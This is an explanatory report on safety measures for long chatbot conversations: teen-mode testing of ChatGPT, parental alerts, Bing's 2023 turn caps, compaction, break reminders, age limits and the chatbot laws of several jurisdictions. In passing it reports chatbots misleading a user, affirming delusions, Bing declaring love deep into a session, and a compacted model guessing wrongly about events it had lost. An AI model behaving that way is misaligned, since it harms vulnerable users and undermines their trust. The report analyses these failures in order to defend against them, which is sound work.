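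The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or take part in sexual role-play. It was less reliable at directing teenagers to sources of help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or general medical help. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

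A separate test covered the alerts OpenAI sends to parents when it detects a serious risk. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. In the institute's other testing, which ran for weeks, four alerts arrived. Before the launch, they came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they came within an hour of testing on the topic.

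OpenAI disputed the results, telling Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It called the findings inaccurate for the same reason in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. The story also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.

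The institute learned about the delay when it showed OpenAI a draft, and the company said it was about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its conclusion. It did not publish how many accounts were in each group, which makes it harder to judge who is right. If five had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, the 95% upper limit on the alert rate in such conversations would be about 45%, which would still be poor for explicit talk of suicide.

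The institute also infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversation rather than on how serious a message is. Its evidence is weak because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so the time since linking could explain the alerts instead. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for several days, and then holding the same crisis conversation.

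OpenAI told Fried that, in its larger-scale data, the number of hotlines shown to users under 18 rose over the same period. Both findings could be right, because if more teenagers discuss a crisis, the total number of hotlines shown can rise while the share of such conversations that include one falls. The fall the institute found, from 33% to 23%, may also have a cause other than the teen mode, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September.

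Across nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a person has spent talking.

In another conversation, the tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies from a new version the user preferred. This is a bad time to enrol someone in a product test, even if they agreed to such tests when signing up.

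### Privacy and detection

To detect these failures, a company has to examine conversations that people think of as private, including their most painful ones. There is also too much for people to read in full. OpenAI's estimate amounts to about 560,000 users a week with possible psychosis or mania. Spending 15 minutes on each case would require 3,500 full-time reviewers. Brooks's transcripts alone would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Programs therefore have to do most of the reading, and people can look only at the cases that seem most serious.

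Reading messages may not be enough. In a clinical viewpoint article, Morrin and co-authors argue that people can deteriorate even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe, for instance by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from others. A company could spot some of this from how long a person spends chatting at night. That is less intrusive than reading the conversation, though many people would still object to a company inferring things about their mental health from when they are awake.

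A company that deletes conversations after a week protects users from leaks and curious employees, but it can't reconstruct a decline that took three weeks. OpenAI's safety summaries are a reasonable compromise, since they are short notes, kept for a limited time, that can change the assistant's reply without anyone else learning what the user said.

Alerting someone else can also endanger the user. One of the teenagers in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test was a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out. An alert to that parent could have made things worse. The institute wants alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation, which would help a caring parent act but could also give an abusive parent more information to use against the child. In a case like this, a hotline or another trusted adult would be safer.

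Privacy also limits who can check a company's work, because developers usually can't share real conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders can pose as users, as the institute did, or ask people to donate their transcripts. Brooks let Adler read his whole transcript, but only after realising that ChatGPT had misled him, and someone who still believes the chatbot has no reason to hand over the conversation.

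## Capping conversation length, and the alternatives

Monitoring can catch a bad conversation only after it has begun. A conversation cap stops every long conversation, good or bad, at a fixed point, so nobody has to build a classifier or read private messages. Microsoft capped Bing conversations two days after its chief technology officer told Roose that he could not explain the chatbot's replies.

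### The Bing cap

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user cleared the context by clicking a broom icon. Microsoft said it set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the model.

Many users disliked the limit. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. On 21 February, Microsoft acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back, both to search more effectively and to interact better with the chatbot. It raised the session limit slightly that day and five more times by June.

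| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) gives the date of the 20-turn limit, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reproduces the June announcement. People found it hard to predict when a session would end, so Microsoft added a turn counter and a coloured signal below each reply.

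Microsoft's repairs to Bing may have mattered more than the cap. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the chatbot had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions. Microsoft added tags that helped it track who had written what, then loosened the limits. In a post that Digital Trends quotes, Yusuf Mehdi credited the March increase to engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience". By late March the limit was above 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had first said problems arose. If Bing behaved well in those longer sessions, the cap cannot have been the reason. But Microsoft seems not to have published failure rates for any of these limits, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

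Raising a cap in steps is a sensible way to test longer conversations in use, because the developer can measure the newly allowed turns before raising it again. In the invented sample of 1,000 conversations used earlier, 50 have more than 15 turns, so raising the cap from 15 to 20 adds 250 replies. Collecting 3,000 of these replies would take about 12,000 conversations. If none of the 3,000 failed, and failures were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate at those turns would be about 0.1%. Only ten conversations in 1,000 go past 30 turns, so the same check on turns 31 to 40 would take 30,000 conversations.

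### What "Nobody hits 30" can show

On 22 September 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, wrote about the 30-turn limit: "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously." Parakhin added in the post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, that even regular paper research never came close. Parakhin now saw the limit mainly as a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. Automating that reminder would have required an extra call to the model, which would have made Bing slower.

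The share of sessions that reach a cap is a good measure of how many people it affects. If many sessions had ended at exactly 30 turns, the limit would have been cutting people off, and Parakhin was well placed to know whether that was happening. If "nobody" means "very few people", his remark is reasonable evidence that the limit rarely inconvenienced Bing's users at the time.

It is weaker evidence about how long people want to talk. Before the cap, about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages (at least 25 turns). During the seven months of limits that followed, people who wanted to chat for hours could have switched to another chatbot, and those who stayed may have learned to keep their sessions short. Parakhin's example of paper research is also very different from the personal conversations that had gone wrong.

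The remark is not evidence that the cap made Bing safer. Taken literally, it is evidence against it, because a limit that nobody reaches cannot prevent harm.

### When a cap reduces failures

If every reply in the invented sample has a 0.1% chance of being a failure, the 4,700 replies will contain 4.7 failures on average. A cap of 15 turns would cut short the 50 longer conversations. If those users get their remaining replies in new sessions, the expected number of failures is still 4.7. If they all give up, the total falls to 3,650 replies and about 3.7 expected failures, but only because people use the assistant less.

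The result is very different if the failure rate is 0.01% up to turn 15 and 1% afterwards. The first 15 turns contain 3,650 replies and the later turns 1,050, so without a cap the expected number of failures is 3,650 × 0.01% + 1,050 × 1%, or about 10.9. With a 15-turn cap, every reply comes within the first 15 turns of its session, so the expected number falls to 4,700 × 0.01%, or about 0.5, even if everyone carries on in new sessions.

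A cap on conversation length can help people who carry on talking in a new session only if the risk rises with session length and a fresh start brings it back down. The evidence that risk rises with length is mixed, since some models get worse over a long conversation and others hardly change.

The cap also has to be set at the right length. The next table uses the rising failure rate and assumes that everyone carries on after being cut off.

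| Cap | Conversations cut off | New sessions needed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| 5 turns | 300 (30%) | 560 | 0.5 |
| 15 turns | 50 (5%) | 100 | 0.5 |
| 30 turns | 10 (1%) | 30 | 6.9 |

The 5-turn cap interrupts six times as many conversations as the 15-turn cap but prevents no more failures. The 30-turn cap interrupts very few, but more than half of the failures still happen because every session can run 15 turns past the point where the failure rate starts to rise. A developer who doesn't know where that point is can easily set a cap that is too strict or nearly useless.

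In this sample, the 1% of conversations that a cap would cut off contain 21% of all turns. The cap would mostly affect the people who use the assistant most, who would have to explain their task again each time. The effect also depends on the product. The data workers in *I Need to Find That One Chart* averaged 29.5 turns per session, so a 30-turn limit that few Bing users noticed would interrupt many of them, often while they were correcting a chart.

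### What a new session leaves in place

When Bing users clicked the broom icon in February 2023, the old conversation was removed from the context. In later products, a new session may begin with notes from earlier ones, and users of any product can paste in old text. Microsoft weakened the separation between conversations in June 2023, when it raised the limit from 20 turns to 30 and told users they could continue old conversations that had hit the limit.

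Memory carried between sessions can remove much of a cap's benefit. In the example with the rising failure rate, the 15-turn cap moves 1,050 replies into new sessions. If a fresh start resets the risk completely, the whole sample has about 0.5 expected failures. If notes from the earlier session keep the failure rate for those replies at 0.2%, the total is about 2.5. If the notes carry over all of the risk, the total is 10.9, the same as without a cap.

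The person also remembers the old conversation, so someone who has come to believe in a great discovery will describe it in the first message of the next session. Under the original Bing cap, Roose's 61 turns would have taken 13 sessions and exceeded the daily limit, but he could have asked about the shadow self at the start of any session.

Clearing everything can also be dangerous. If someone mentions suicide and then starts a new session, a model with no memory will have no record of it. In August 2025, OpenAI was researching how its models could respond appropriately in that situation. The safety summaries it introduced in 2026 carry forward only a few relevant facts. That seems better than keeping or deleting the whole conversation, because the model gets the warning without 60 turns of its own earlier replies.

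### Limits on text, and compaction

A limit on the amount of text reflects context length more closely than a limit on the number of turns. Five turns about a pasted contract can fill more of the context than 50 turns of small talk. Every model can read only so much text at once, so a product that always sends the full conversation will eventually reach a text limit. Users can't easily tell how much text they have left, though they can count turns.

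Compaction lets the conversation continue past that point, but it can lose recent events. In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?*, EshAlora (2026) describes playing out a thriller with Claude models since August in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages, which the app had compacted at least six times. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 no longer had any record of events from a few scenes earlier and guessed wrong about one of them.

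After earlier compactions, the app had given Claude a file of the full conversation to consult. This time the file began only at the latest compaction. Claude also tried a tool that reads past chats, but the tool withheld the text because a safety classifier had flagged this chat. A separate search of the chat worked but found nothing later than 21 September. EshAlora couldn't tell whether the flag or a recent change to the app had removed the older part of the file. The app gave no warning, and EshAlora had to retell the important events so Claude could write them down.

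This is one user's account, and part of it relies on the models' descriptions of their own tools. Still, the wrong guess shows how a model can continue smoothly after losing something important. That spoils the plot of a thriller, but in a conversation with someone in distress, the missing detail could be an overdose they mentioned three days earlier.

A summary can also record a user's delusion as fact, for example by stating that the user "has discovered a new formula". None of the safety studies described earlier compares a compacted conversation with the same conversation in full. A developer could make this comparison by sending the same final message after each version and grading the replies.

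To avoid some of these problems, the assistant could write a short summary of the conversation, let the user correct it, and start a new session from the corrected text. EshAlora did something similar by hand. The method suits work and games better than delusional conversations, in which the user would approve a summary that included the delusion.

### Switching to another model

An app can also keep the conversation and change the model. When Claude's safeguards first stopped a reply in EshAlora's chat, the app offered to continue with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or let the user edit the message. EshAlora had only asked why the replies had started to include a certain kind of reasoning block. Based on the warning's label, the filter appears to have wrongly flagged this as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

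False alarms like this are annoying, but switching models can also fail when the alarm is correct, because the new model reads the same history, including the old model's bad replies. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, some models handled a long delusional history much better than others. A developer should therefore choose a replacement that handles long, difficult histories well, since a model that is safer in short tests could still do worse on them.

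### Break reminders

A break reminder is a message suggesting that people stop, or showing how long they have been talking. Unlike a cap, it lets them continue. It also leaves the context unchanged, so if a model gets worse as the conversation grows, a reminder helps only when the person takes a break and later starts a new conversation.

By August 2025, ChatGPT was encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that Character.AI would show all users a reminder after an hour of talking to a chatbot. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how many people stop when they see a reminder. To find out, a company could show reminders to a random half of its users and compare how long the two groups keep talking and how much they talk late at night.

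In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people start treating a chatbot as human even though they know it is an AI, and that interrupting them with a reminder can disrupt a growing attachment. This is plausible, but someone who is deeply attached has probably seen the same reminder many times and may dismiss it without reading it.

Reminders can also be badly timed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that ChatGPT's reminders depend on the length of a single chat. Reminders timed this way won't reach a person who keeps opening new chats, but reminders based on total time would.

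### Daily limits and limits for minors

A daily limit restricts a person's total use of the assistant, which a session limit does not. Bing needed both, because with only a 5-turn session limit, someone could have talked all night in short sessions. But a daily limit doesn't necessarily shorten the context, since the person may return to the same conversation the next day. People can also get around a daily limit by using another account or chatbot.

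On 29 October 2025, Character.AI introduced a daily chat limit for users under 18, as a step towards ending their open-ended chats by 25 November. According to the company's statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), the limit would start at two hours a day and shrink over the following weeks. The company was also working on a version of the app in which teenagers could make videos and stories with the characters.

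Microsoft wanted to stop its model from becoming confused, whereas Character.AI cited reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If that concern is right, a product could harm some users even if testing found nothing wrong with any of its replies. The developer would have to follow users over time to find out.

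Limits for minors also depend on knowing which users are minors. TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* describes a system that estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they choose to talk to. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about the age checks, though child safety advocates praised the ban.

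SiliconANGLE put the number of users at 20 million, with about 10% of them affected by the ban. If an age check identified 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would miss 200,000 minors and restrict 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. The company could let those adults prove their age, but that would require them to hand over more personal information.

Even a perfect age check would do nothing for adults such as Allan Brooks.

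### Letting the assistant end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. Anthropic intended this as a last resort for users who persisted with abusive or harmful requests after Claude had repeatedly tried to redirect them, and presented the feature mainly as a precaution for the model's welfare. After Claude ended a conversation, the user could immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

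This approach doesn't interrupt someone who is 60 turns into a harmless coding task, but it relies on the model's judgement when that judgement may be worst. A model that has started affirming a user's delusion won't identify abuse or any other reason to stop. Ending a conversation can also leave someone without help, and Anthropic instructed Claude not to do it when people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

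### What the law requires in December 2026

California, New York and China all have rules on long conversations with companion chatbots. The rules in force require reminders, and none of them caps how long an adult can talk.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires its reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) covers users of any age but does not mention breaks. China's rules came into force on 15 July 2026, and the law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

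| Place | Who must get the reminder | When | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing interaction | The user is not communicating with a human |
| China | All users of the services covered | After every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to the time spent |

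Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts the reminder in a separate sentence and applies it to continuous use in general. A provider that follows the broader reading will satisfy both.

These intervals are long compared with the conversations that first caused concern. Roose and Bing averaged about 30 turns an hour, so three hours at that pace would be about 90 turns. Bing declared its love at turn 44, and the conversation would have ended before the first three-hour reminder. California's act also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it's unclear whether the timer restarts when someone takes a short break or opens a new chat.

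The laws don't cover every chat assistant. China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't offer such interaction. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general assistants. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

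The penalties also vary. In California, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In China, a provider that refuses to correct a violation may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and ordered to stop the service. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

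China goes further for minors, requiring providers to offer a minors' mode with settings that include a time limit and barring them from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18. Providers also may not keep a user of any age talking after the user asks to leave. They must send the authorities a safety assessment that covers how long people use the service, both before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Chinese regulators may therefore receive the kind of data on long use that companies elsewhere have not published.

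California is moving from reminders to time limits for minors who use chatbots. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking with ChatGPT. The law will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. The law also amends the section of California law that contains the three-hour reminder (LegiScan, 2026, *Companion chatbots*). New California laws normally take effect in January of the following year at the earliest, so developers still have to follow the existing reminder rule in December 2026.

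### Someone in crisis at the limit

A hard stop is most dangerous when a person has just asked for help. Suppose someone writes at turn 15 that they plan to kill themselves that night, and the app replies that it is time to start a new topic. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If a cap cut off 5% of them, it would affect about 60,000 people a week.

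A stop message alone would also not meet legal requirements. SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. China's rules require providers to step in when someone's life is clearly at risk and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact.

If the developer lifted the cap whenever a classifier detected a crisis, the most vulnerable people could have the longest conversations, perhaps with a model whose safeguards have weakened.

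A more promising approach is to keep the chat open and change what the model reads. When the chat reaches the length limit, the app would show a crisis line and start a fresh context containing the person's latest messages and a short note about the danger. It could also switch to a model that has done well in tests of long crisis conversations. The person could keep talking without explaining everything again.

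This handover could fail if the classifier misses the crisis or the note gets an important fact wrong. Before relying on it, the developer should run simulated crisis conversations up to the limit and grade the first few replies after the handover. Some of the simulated users should mention the danger only once, early on, because a summary is most likely to leave out a detail that nobody has repeated.
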